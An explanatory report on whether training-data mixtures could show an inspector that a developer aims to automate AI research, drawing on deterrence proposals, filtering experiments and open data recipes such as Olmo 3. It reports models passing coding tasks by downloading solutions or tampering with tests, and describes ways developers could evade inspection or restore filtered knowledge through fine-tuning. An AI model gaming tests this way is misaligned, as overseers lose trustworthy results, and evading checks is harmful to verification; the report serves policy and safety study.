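# Training data composition as a signature of a model's intended capabilities

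## What training data is, and why an inspector would look at it

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gets its abilities from training data. The data is mostly text: web pages, computer code, scientific papers, worked problems and, increasingly, material written by other AI models. Developers choose it carefully because it shapes what the model does well. An inspector who could see the data might therefore work out, at least roughly, what the developer was trying to build. Whether this is possible matters to governments because some proposals for limiting dangerous AI development depend on telling one training project from another.

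One such proposal concerns deterrence. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that major powers would act to stop a rival from building AI far beyond human ability, and that the expectation of sabotage should deter states from starting destabilizing AI projects. The responses they describe range from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers. They named the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

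In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) single out automated AI research as the activity to deter. They distinguish this research, in which AI systems develop better AI with little or no human help, from today's, in which AI assists people. They consider automated research the most plausible path to one state's dominance, and also a plausible way for everyone to lose control of the resulting AI.

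Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects requires knowing which projects are dangerous. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, describes two ways a state could get this wrong. In the first, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when China is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States responds with sabotage, and China may retaliate. In the second, American intelligence misses a new model design and China reaches superintelligence first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognized this difficulty and wanted states to find ways to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable use, so that nobody attacks a data center that only runs a consumer service.

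One of the ways they suggest is AI-assisted inspection, in which an AI system on the site would examine a facility's code and commands and report little more than whether the facility was creating a destabilizing model. They call the idea speculative, and they do not mention training data. That is a gap, because largely the same code can train a model on very different text. For example, the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, whose *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six openly released models, used a single software framework for pretraining and mid-training, two stages with quite different material. An inspector who read only the code would have trouble telling what the model was learning.

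An inspector can learn even less about a training run's purpose from signals measured outside the building. In a large run, thousands of chips compute together and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the facility's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for that rhythm. On simulated power readings, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. But other loads with a similar rhythm also set it off, and a run that builds a customer-service assistant has the same sort of rhythm as one that builds an automated researcher.

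Inspections can expose sensitive information. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the dispute in early 1963, when Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have given assurance, but they would also have given each side a chance to spy. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. The problem is acute for training data, which AI companies guard as a trade secret and which can include private information about users. An inspector should therefore know what the data can show before asking for it.

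### Stages of training and the data mixture

Developers count training data in tokens, the units of text a model reads, each roughly a short word or part of a word. They feed the tokens to the model in stages.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next token in a passage, across trillions of tokens. The largest *K2-Horizon* model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. A model gets most of its knowledge and general command of language from pretraining, which also uses most of the compute.

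Mid-training uses the same training task as pretraining but different data. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected data, with more long documents, reasoning, coding and instruction following. They also added agent trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an AI system working through a task, including its actions, tool outputs and corrections. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) say in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that pretraining data usually contains almost none of these.

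Post-training comes last and shapes how the model behaves and works on tasks. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers, which used 330 billion tokens for the K2 flagship. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, for example in a software sandbox or with a search engine. An automatic check scores each outcome, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. During reinforcement learning, the model writes much of the text it learns from. The developer supplies the tasks and the scoring, which add little to a token count. An inspector who looked only at collections of documents could miss them altogether.

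The boundaries between stages are loose. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) acknowledges that mid-training has no standard definition. Its working definition covers any phase between pretraining and posttraining, usually with less data than pretraining and more than fine-tuning. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that developers use the term differently. A rule that required disclosure of "pretraining data" alone would therefore give developers a reason to move the data an inspector cares about to another stage.

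The data mixture is the share of training tokens that comes from each kind of source. Developers do not simply take what the internet offers. For Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a procedure that goes roughly like this:

1. Train many very small models, each on a different mixture.
2. Measure how well each one does on a set of test tasks.
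3. Fit a statistical model that predicts test results from the mixture.
4. Search for the mixture with the best predicted average, without repeating scarce sources too often.

The mixture depends on which test tasks the developer chooses. When the Olmo team swapped in tests that emphasized question answering, mathematics or coding, the procedure produced mixtures that favored the ability being tested. This is the best reason to think composition could carry information about intent, since the developer's goals directly affect the mixture. But it is a limited reason, because all three targets are broad and ordinary, and a preference for coding is very different from a plan to automate research.

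Shares can mislead without token counts, because a small share of a large run can still be a lot of data. One percent of a 10-trillion-token run is 100 billion tokens. Papers from the preprint server arXiv make up 0.86% of Olmo 3's pretraining data, or 50.8 billion tokens. Agent trajectories make up 10% of the 500-billion-token mid-training run of Singhal and colleagues, or 50.3 billion tokens. The second share is nearly twelve times the first, but the amounts are almost equal.

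Even totals need checking, because developers repeat data. The Olmo team had only 21.4 billion tokens of arXiv papers and trained the model on them more than twice on average.

The stage at which a model sees the data also matters. Singhal and colleagues ran mid-training on 100 billion tokens with and without agent trajectories, then gave both models the same fine-tuning. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the model with no mid-training scored 59.7%. Mid-training raised the score to 60.5% without the trajectories and 63.5% with them. About 10 billion tokens of trajectories accounted for most of the gain, yet they would make up less than 0.1% of a pretraining run the size of K2's. An inspector therefore needs to know the share, the total and the stage, because accurate information about only one of them can still mislead.

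### Accuracy, kind and aim

When a developer describes its training data, an inspector has three questions, which call for different evidence: whether the description matches the data the developer actually used, what kind of data it is, and what the presence of that kind of data indicates about the developer's aim.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a prover, which trained the model and makes claims about it, and a verifier, which checks those claims. A prover that declares its computing can still break a rule in two ways. It can lie about what it did, or it can truthfully declare something forbidden and hope the verifier fails to notice, for example by openly listing a dataset that contains prohibited biological sequences. The verifier therefore has to establish that the declared training took place as described and, separately, that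 it had the required properties, including the kinds of data involved.

An inspector needs to succeed at both of these tasks, because a cryptographic proof that the declared data went into the model is of little use if nobody can tell what the data is for, and an analysis of the data is useless if the developer trained on something else. Baker and colleagues argue more generally that a regime is about as strong as its weakest part, since a cheat will target the part where detection is least likely. They add that a regime also needs to check for undeclared computing, which no study of declared data can cover.

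Their framework covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for months. In their example, a rule about 90% of a leading model's training data falls within its scope, but a rule about all of it may not, because a developer could break the stricter rule with a small amount of computing. This limit matters for the K2 flagship, whose mid-training and fine-tuning together make up about 13% of its tokens. A check that covered 90% of the tokens could miss all of the fine-tuning data and most of the mid-training data, which gave the model its specialized abilities.

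A developer's aim is harder to establish, and Baker and colleagues largely leave that question to others. They set out to verify compliance with technical rules, and treat writing rules that serve a policy goal as a separate unsolved problem. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors halting the race to superintelligence, argues that a developer can bring automated research closer without aiming at it. A model built to be the best in the world at programming will probably also be better at AI development, whatever its makers intended. If that is right, the training data of a very good coding product and of an early automated researcher could overlap heavily, and an inspector could know every document in the set and still be unsure which of the two the developer meant to build.

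Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence does not need a precise line, and that a huge fleet of AIs autonomously engineering the next generation would be a clear enough case. That seems fair, but they are describing an activity, and training data is evidence about an earlier step, the making of a model that could take part in it. MIRI objects that waiting for the fleet to start work leaves almost no time to react, and that an earlier line is hard to draw because ordinary AI progress is so broad. Training data would matter most to an inspector at that earlier line, where it would give more warning, but about conduct that is less obviously wrong.

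### What counts as a signature

An inspector looks for a signature, which is a feature of the data that is much more common in runs with a given aim than in runs without it. Almost all research-automation runs presumably include a lot of computer code, for example, but this is nearly useless for spotting them because almost all other runs do too.

The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the number of times more often a feature appears when a hypothesis is true than when it is false. To use it, turn the initial suspicion into odds, multiply by the ratio, and turn the result back into a probability:

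odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The following figures are invented to show the arithmetic. An inspector initially puts a 20% chance on a training run being meant to automate AI research, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The inspector then looks for one of two features.

| | Common feature | Rare feature |
|---|---|---|
| Present in research-automation runs | 90% | 60% |
| Present in other runs | 60% | 3% |
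| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 20 |
| Suspicion if the inspector finds it | about 27% | about 83% |
| Suspicion if the inspector does not find it | about 6% | about 9% |

The common feature appears in more research-automation runs than the rare one does, but finding it raises the odds only from 0.25 to 0.375 (0.25 × 1.5), a probability of about 27%. Finding the rare feature raises the odds to 5 to 1 (0.25 × 20), although it is absent from four in ten of those runs. As the bottom row shows, failing to find the common feature is stronger evidence that a run is not for research automation than failing to find the rare one, because research-automation runs so seldom lack the common feature.

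The starting suspicion matters as much as the ratio. If only 2% of runs aimed at automating research, finding the rare feature would raise the probability that a run had that aim to about 29%, and an inspector who raised the alarm at every such finding would be wrong about seven times in ten. That error rate might be tolerable if an alarm led only to a request for more documents, but it is plainly too high if an alarm could lead to sabotage.

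The percentage for "other runs" also depends on which other runs the inspector has in mind. The power detector of Kimpson and colleagues has a likelihood ratio of about 96 when the alternative is a data center that serves a model to users. The ratio would be far lower if the alternative were a facility whose machines happen to cycle once a second. For training data, the relevant alternative is the most similar legitimate project, such as a coding assistant or a tool for scientists. Using an average over all language models instead would make the test look stronger than it is.

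The percentages also change once developers know what inspectors look for. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of hiding the power rhythm. Only varying the amount of work in each step to an extreme degree beat their detector, and in small-scale tests that took 93% to 267% more computing for the same result. This signature is reassuring because a developer needs extra computing to hide it. A telltale dataset would deserve similar confidence only if the developer lost the ability it was after by leaving the dataset out or swapping it for something innocent-looking.

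## Filtering experiments: whether removing data removes an ability

Training data can reveal what a developer wants a model to do only if the model's abilities depend heavily on the data. Researchers can test this by training two models in the same way, leaving one subject out of the second model's data, and comparing what the two can do. If the second model is just as good at the missing subject, an inspector would gain nothing by looking for that subject in the data.

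These experiments are expensive because each comparison requires training a model from scratch. The large AI companies could afford to run them at full scale, but Stella Biderman of the nonprofit research group EleutherAI called the companies "incredibly secretive" about pretraining in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). The published evidence therefore comes from fairly small models. Most of it also comes from people who wanted to keep dangerous knowledge out of models, rather than to work out what a developer is trying to build.

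### Removing dangerous biology

Biderman helped to run the most thorough of these experiments, reported in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The experiment used a set of models with 6.9 billion parameters each. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold whatever the model learns.) The team pretrained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then trained it on 50 billion tokens of mid-training data with more instructional and specialized material. The baseline model got unfiltered data. For the others, the team first removed text on biology that might help someone make a weapon.

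The filter had two steps:

1. A language model read research papers on the dangerous topics and listed technical terms that seldom appear in ordinary text. A simple search then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed.
2. A small classifier, which the team had trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, read each flagged document and estimated whether it really dealt with the dangerous topics. This step could clear, for instance, a health notice about coughing that happened to mention pathogens.

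The team's "strong" filter used only the first step and removed every flagged document, 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the mid-training documents. The "weak" filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in mid-training, where it removed 5.0%. Even the most compute-intensive version added less than 1% to training compute.

To measure the loss, the team used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so the team made two stricter versions. The first dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone. The second measured the probability the model assigned to each answer, without showing it the options together. Guessing would score about 25% on either version.

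| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology, options shown | 43% | 35% | 34% |
| Dangerous biology, options hidden | 36% | 24% | 27% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56% | 56% | 58% |

The filtered models scored at about the level of guessing when the answer options were hidden, but kept at least half of their advantage over guessing when the options were shown. Some of that remaining advantage may be test-taking skill. In a side experiment, the team trained filtered models on biology documents full of deliberate errors, and the scores often went up. The team suspected that the documents had made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

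General ability hardly changed. The models had the same design and amount of training, so the measured difference in biology scores must come almost entirely from the data.

The result is less useful for judging intent. The baseline model learned some weapons biology from ordinary web and scientific text, though nobody chose its data for that purpose. Because text containing weapons biology is common in training data, finding it gives an inspector only weak evidence about the developer's aims. Its thorough absence is still good evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

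### Putting the knowledge back

Filtering out a dangerous subject is reassuring only if the knowledge is hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore it by fine-tuning the filtered models on papers about the dangerous topics, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models showed substantial resistance throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, quickly stopped working even when the model was fine-tuned on harmless Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores. Circuit breaking had apparently hidden knowledge that the model still had, whereas the filtered models had never learned it.

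However, 305 million tokens is less than 0.06% of each model's training data, and each fine-tuning attempt took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who could do this much fine-tuning could easily do more. They expect the real obstacle to be getting good data, since the WMDP papers and test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

That obstacle might stop an amateur who downloads a model, but it would not stop a state or a large company, which is the party with something to hide in an inspection. Such a developer could easily add the missing subject after showing an inspector a clean pretraining set. The mid-training of the K2 flagship alone used more than 6,000 times as many tokens as this fine-tuning.

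A developer can also supply the missing facts in the prompt. With another AI model's help, the team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put each abstract in the prompt with its question. Both the filtered models and the baseline did well. Filtering had removed stored facts but not the ability to use facts given in the prompt. Circuit breaking did interfere with that ability, but no defense the team tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

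This gap is probably wider for AI research than for weapons. Some of the most dangerous biological details are hard to find, whereas most machine-learning papers are public and a research system could look them up. A company could also give its system all its unpublished results.

A list of training documents also doesn't establish what a model learned from them. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went beyond filtering by interleaving normal training with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the resulting one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning on medical papers as a model that had only been filtered. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) trained on sensitive subjects but steered much of what the model learned about each one into a separate part of the network.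 Deleting the virology part left a model about as poor at virology as one that had never seen the subject. An inspector who found virology papers in the data for either kind of run could be wrong to conclude that the finished model knew virology. To avoid this mistake, the inspector would need the training settings as well as the data.

### Finer filters and larger models

An experiment at Anthropic produced a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a model from scratch on the rest. It scored 30.8% on weapons-related questions, against 33.7% for a model trained on the unfiltered data. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The team saw no significant loss in general knowledge,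 science, code or prose, and results in mathematics were noisy. They had picked a filtering cutoff that protected those abilities.

Of the six methods, asking a large Claude model to flag harmful text was the most accurate on test documents written by an AI. But when the team added it as a second check on real pretraining data, the filtered model did slightly better on the weapons questions than an unfiltered one. The team suspected that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. An inspector's classifier could fail in the same way if its makers tested it only on artificial examples.

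These filters are also weak because they keep or discard whole documents. A model can still learn about disease from a few sentences in an article about farming. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained a classifier to label each token as medical or not. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced the medical tokens.

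Replacing the tokens worked best. With this method, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole documents removed instead, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering brought the model's scores on two sets of medical exam questions close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered its biology scores and did not affect its scores in other subjects.

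The difference between 30 and 7,000 suggests that scattered medical passages in documents about other subjects taught the model a good deal of medicine. A description of the data mixture that lists only web pages, papers and code would not show those passages.

Even small amounts of data that a filter misses can matter. Rathi and Radford found that slightly more labeling errors made the filter much less effective. Roland and colleagues left half of their training data unlabeled, so the filter missed any sensitive text in that half. The resulting models predicted text on the supposedly removed subjects as well as an unfiltered model would after 85% of its training. Part of that figure reflects general language ability, which helps a model predict any text. Still, an inspector who examined most of a training set and found nothing on a subject would have poor grounds for saying that the model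 could not have learned it.

Both teams found that filtering became more effective as models grew. Roland and colleagues tested models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Their explanation is that a small model improves at specialist text mainly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from any text. A larger model has already learned that, so more of its improvement must come from the specialist text itself.

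If the trend continues, the data would be a better guide to what the most powerful models know than to what small ones know. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses or from a handful of examples in the prompt. The leading models are far larger than any in these experiments, so nobody outside the companies that build them can say whether the trend holds at that scale.

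### From biology to AI research

An inspector who wanted to apply these findings to automated AI research would have to accept four claims, which have very different support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| A model that never saw a narrow factual subject knows little about it | Measured, in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters |
| The same holds for the largest models | Extrapolated from a trend measured up to 5 billion parameters |
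| A model that never saw machine-learning research cannot do AI research | Conjecture |
| A developer who includes such research intends to automate it | Conjecture, and probably false |

The third claim is doubtful because AI research is a different kind of ability. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on scientific facts because they are precise and come from a small subset of documents. Filtering has worked less well against broad tendencies such as toxic language. AI research requires some precise facts, but it also requires programming, mathematics and judgment about which experiments are worth running, which a model could learn from many sources.

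Programming is the easiest of these to test. Roland and colleagues filtered out only Lisp, a rare language that stood in for a company's private code. The model kept all the mainstream languages, so the experiment shows that a niche can be separated but doesn't test whether programming in general can be.

Training a model only on old text comes closer to a real test of whether removing data removes an ability. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, when digital computers did not exist. They showed a series of such models a few Python programs and asked for new ones. Without code in their training data, the models had very little programming ability. Even with 100 attempts at each problem, they solved far fewer problems than matching models trained on the modern web, and every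 correct answer was a one-line program or a small change to an example. Results improved with scale, but slowly.

Most of the difference disappeared after fine-tuning, at least at a low level of skill. In *talkie-1930-coder*, a developer using the name ricdomolm used 100,000 agent trajectories from software work to fine-tune both the pre-1931 model and a model pretrained on web text. On 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the pre-1931 model fixed about 20 bugs per run and the web model about 26. That gap is not much bigger than the variation between repeated runs of the same model. The old text was also full of scanning errors, which make learning less efficient, so the missing code may explain only part of the gap.

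Both scores are only around 5%, compared with about 60% for the models of Singhal and colleagues, so the comparison cannot show that trajectories would make up for missing code in a strong model. It does show that a modest amount of data late in training can matter more than a very large difference in pretraining. Such data can pass on the abilities of the model that produced it.

Adding specialist text has had weaker effects than removing it. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) reports that further training existing language models on material such as bug reports, commit messages and developers' discussions produced small and mostly inconclusive gains on software-engineering tasks. Models trained from scratch on that material usually did much worse, both on those tasks and on general language. If AI research is similar, a large collection of machine-learning papers might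 add little to a model already trained on a broad range of text, and a developer could leave the papers out without weakening the model much.

The closest work on AI text concerns how models behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that varying the pretraining text about AI systems shifted models' dispositions. Adding favorable text about AI lowered average performance on seven general tests by at most 4 percentage points. In an online discussion of the paper, one of the researchers predicted that filtering out text about misaligned AI would badly damage a model's understanding of AI and could harm efforts to automate alignment research. An inspector would hope for this kind of effect, but it is only a prediction. Chen and colleagues also proposed removing papers that describe how an AI could deceive or sabotage people, but left the experiment to others.

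None of these experiments removed machine-learning research from otherwise ordinary data and measured whether the model could still do research. A plausible guess is that the model would know fewer methods and results but could read about them when needed, as the filtered biology models did. Removing all code and mathematics would damage its research ability much more, but would also make the model useless as a coding assistant or a tool for scientists.

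Experimental judgment is harder still to filter, because nobody knows which documents teach it. O'Brien and colleagues could build their list of terms from thousands of papers that experts had already marked as relevant. Rathi and Radford point out that even a good classifier only finds text about a subject, but the text that most improves an ability may be about something else. In medicine, these two kinds of text overlap enough for filtering to work. For experimental judgment, useful text might include debugging discussions, laboratory notes from other sciences and arguments about statistics, none of which would stand out as text to remove.

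The fourth claim fails because ordinary developers want the same data, as the arXiv papers in Olmo 3's training data show. Code is even harder to treat as suspicious, because a developer with no interest in programming may still have a reason to include it. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2025) mentions anecdotal evidence that code in pretraining improves performance on unrelated tasks.

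## The training data of ordinary models

An inspector can call a data mixture suspicious only by comparing it with ordinary ones, and most developers keep theirs secret. The Allen Institute for AI, however, released the data from every stage of Olmo 3's training. The institute wanted general models that could chat, recall facts, write code, do mathematics and use tools, so the data shows how much technical material a developer with those ordinary aims will use. Because the true mixture is known, researchers can also use Olmo 3 to test methods that estimate a mixture from a model's outputs.

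### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Ettinger and colleagues describe two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, that share nearly all their data. The table groups the sources for the two main stages by kind. A dash means the stage had no separate source of that kind.

| Kind of data | Pretraining | Mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4.51 trillion (76.1%) | 27.4 billion (27.4%) |
| Academic PDFs | 805 billion (13.6%) | 5.0 billion (5.0%) |
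| Code | 409 billion (6.9%) | 20.0 billion (20.0%) |
| Mathematics | 152 billion (2.6%) | 19.2 billion (19.2%) |
| arXiv papers | 50.8 billion (0.86%) | – |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 2.5 billion (0.04%) | – |
| Questions and answers | – | 13.9 billion (13.9%) |
| Worked reasoning | – | 8.3 billion (8.3%) |
| Instructions with responses | – | 6.1 billion (6.1%) |
| Total tokens | 5.93 trillion | 100 billion |

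The team favored technical text more strongly than the pretraining shares show. It had 8.14 trillion tokens of web pages to choose from and trained on 4.51 trillion. It had only 137 billion tokens of code and 34 billion of mathematical web pages, so it trained on the code about three times on average and on the mathematics about four and a half times.

The selection of web pages also favored technical subjects. The team sorted the pages into 24 topics and used small test models to set each topic's share, which sharply raised the shares of science, mathematics, technology and software development. A declaration that 76% of the data came from web pages would be accurate but omit this choice. The topics are also broad, and a page about training neural networks could easily fall into the same one as a page about geology. An inspector therefore could not determine from even a full breakdown by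 topic how much of the training data was about machine learning.

Mid-training was more technical and used 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the total. It raised the smaller model's average score on mathematics tests from 23.5 to 59.8, and on coding tests from 19.8 to 31.9. The team labels more than half of these tokens synthetic, which mostly means that an AI model wrote or rewrote the text. To make one mathematics set, for example, the team took 7,500 practice problems and generated 100 similar problems from each. It then produced solutions as Python programs, along with conversations discussing them. An inspector could reasonably count that set as mathematics, code or synthetic data.

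The team had ordinary reasons for adding this material late. A small source has little effect when mixed into trillions of tokens. Data that resembles test questions also changes test scores so much that including it earlier could have spoiled comparisons between the other sources. An inspector who found the most deliberately chosen data near the end of a run could not treat its position as a sign of concealment.

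The next stage trained the models to handle documents of up to about 65,000 tokens. It used 50 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger one. About 66% came from the mid-training mixture and the rest from long academic PDFs, some with AI-written exercises inserted. The team then fine-tuned one version of the larger model to reason before answering, using about 2.25 million examples. Of these, 42% were mathematics and science, 30% were code, and 19% were chat and instruction following.

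Code made up 7% of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens, 20% of its mid-training tokens and 30% of its fine-tuning examples. A developer could truthfully quote any of these figures as the model's share of code. Some developers could not give a single figure for each stage in advance. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes dynamic mixing, in which the shares change during training in response to signals such as the model's current errors. An inspector of such a run would need a record of the changes as well as the original plan.

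### Why a general model contains technical text

Some of the material that might worry an inspector has an ordinary explanation. The Olmo team included arXiv papers mainly because they preserve LaTeX, the notation scientists use to typeset formulas, from which a model can learn to write mathematics properly. The papers also look relevant to automated AI research because machine-learning researchers publish much of their work on arXiv. The copies came from an existing collection that stops in April 2023. The academic PDFs were useful partly because of their length. About 4.5 million of them are longer than 32,000 tokens, and the team used these to teach the models to work with long documents.

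Code is useful training data because many people want models that can program. Some developers also believe that it improves unrelated abilities, and Petty and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence of this. The results of controlled comparisons are more mixed.

*Dolma* (2024), which documents an earlier data set from the Allen Institute, compared several mixtures by training models with 1 billion parameters. The models predicted web text about equally well, but leaving out code made a model worse at predicting code. The test was narrow and the models were small, so it could have missed a benefit to reasoning.

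The Olmo 3 team ran a broader comparison during mid-training. One version of the model got extra web text, question answering and instructions, with no mathematics, code or worked reasoning. Another got extra mathematics, code and reasoning, with no question answering or instructions. The scores below are averages over groups of tests.

| Mid-training mixture | Coding | Mathematics | Multiple choice outside science | Open-ended questions |
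|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra question answering, no code | 11.9 | 27.5 | 78.1 | 72.5 |
| Extra code, mathematics and reasoning | 35.6 | 60.8 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| Final mixture | 31.2 | 57.3 | 77.4 | 73.1 |

The version without code in mid-training did about as well as the final mixture on general questions. The version with extra code did worse, but it also lacked question-and-answer data, which could explain the difference. The comparison cannot isolate code's effect, because the team changed several kinds of data together and all the versions had already been pretrained on a lot of code. It does show that a developer who weights the mixture too heavily toward technical data gets a weaker general assistant.

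Training on software work has had mixed effects on other skills. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), which describes models trained on records of changes to software projects, reports gains on science tests as well as coding tests. Singhal and colleagues, whose recipe comes from the chip company Nvidia, trained their larger model on 65 billion tokens of mostly software material, and its scores in general knowledge, mathematics, code and common sense stayed within 1.2 points of their earlier levels. They had filled a fifth of the mixture with repeated pretraining data to prevent losses. But when they trained a smaller model with settings that changed it faster, its score on a mathematics test still fell from 79.7 to 61.7.

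This disagreement matters less to an inspector than it might seem. Even if code mainly improves programming, a large share of code in the training data suggests only that the developer wanted a model that programs well, which is one of the most common commercial aims in AI.

### From pull requests to agent trajectories

The legitimate models most similar to an automated researcher are those that can carry out long software tasks on their own. Several teams have published how they make training data for such models, mainly from pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a software project that a programmer submits for review. Public projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, have many millions of them. Each contains the changed lines and a description, and often a link to an issue, which is a report of a bug or a missing feature. However, it does not record how the programmer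 found the right file or responded when a test failed.

One way to fill this gap is to reconstruct the work from public pull requests. For each pull request, daVinci-Dev put the issue first, then the full contents of the files that the programmer went on to change, and then the edits in order. A language model added a summary and rewrote uninformative notes such as "fix". The document follows the order in which a programmer would find, read and edit files, but making it did not involve running any of the software. Two overlapping collections, of 4 million and 6 million pull requests, produced 68.6 billion tokens.

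The other way is to have an AI agent do the work again and record what happens. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *No Second Run*, did this on a large scale for 801-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model from the Shanghai Innovation Institute and the company Xinxu AI. Their procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Collect about 260,000 pull requests.
2. For each one, have AI agents rebuild the software as it stood before the change, write an instruction and prepare tests. The tests must fail on the old code and pass on the programmer's own solution. About 220,000 pull requests became usable tasks.
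3. Remove the programmer's solution and the project's history from the copy that the next agent will see.
4. Have a model attempt each task through nine different harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and return the results. This produced about 2 million trajectories.
5. Discard the attempts that fail verification. About 1.1 million remained, with an average length of 91,000 tokens.

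Much of the difficulty lies in making the instruction, the software and the tests agree. For example, a correct solution can fail because a test requires a function name that the instruction never mentions. Models also find ways to pass without solving the problem, such as downloading the published solution, installing a later version of the software that already contains it, or tampering with the tests. Cai and colleagues used AI agents to scan for this behavior and sent suspicious cases to people for review or back for repair.

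A newly formed team that built its whole model in three months used small and medium-sized open models to generate more than 100 billion tokens of trajectories. An inspector could not treat a collection of this size as a sign of exceptional resources or a secret program.

daVinci-Dev also ran agents on real software, but these runs produced only 3.1 billion tokens. It kept failed attempts as well as successful ones so that a model would be trained on what happens after an edit goes wrong. An inspector could not learn from the combined size of the two daVinci-Dev collections that over 95% of the material never involved a running program.

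### How the mixtures compare

Singhal and colleagues built most of their mid-training mixture from pull requests and whole software projects. Their recipe also uses agent trajectories, which they made with more than ten harnesses on tasks in programming, web search and general tool use.

In *MidTool*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to train models to use many kinds of software tools. They started with web pages, PDFs and code that explain how tools work, and had a language model turn suitable documents into questions, answers and worked examples. They also generated trajectories from the formal descriptions of real tools, checking that each call supplied the information the tool required. Mid-training on this data improved the results of models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on three tests of tool use.

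The table lists the stage for each mixture because the percentages have different denominators. The last column gives the main other parts.

| Model or data set | Stage | Tokens | Agent trajectories | Other parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Pretraining | 5.93 trillion | None listed | Web 76%, academic PDFs 14%, code 7% |
| Olmo 3 | Mid-training | 100 billion | None listed | Web 27%, code 20%, mathematics 19% |
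| 801-30B | Early pretraining | 7 trillion | None | Web 48%, code 20% |
| 801-30B | Later pretraining | 4.5 trillion | None | Web 23%, papers 20%, books 17% |
| 801-30B | Final long-document stage | 200 billion | 15% | Material for targeted abilities 11% |
| Nvidia recipe | Mid-training | 500 billion | 10% | Pull requests 41%, whole projects 20%, repeated pretraining data 20% |
| daVinci-Dev | Mid-training | 72 billion | 4%, from live runs | Reconstructed pull requests 96% |
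| MidTool | Mid-training | 20.3 billion | 9% | Web 42%, code 26%, PDFs 23% |

The highest percentage in the table, 15%, is a share of one 200-billion-token stage, in which Cai and colleagues used about 30 billion tokens of agentic data. They had 134 billion tokens of this data available, from pull requests and other sources. The 30 billion tokens were about 0.25% of the 11.8 trillion in the whole run. The Nvidia recipe's 10% comes to more tokens, about 50 billion, because its stage is larger.

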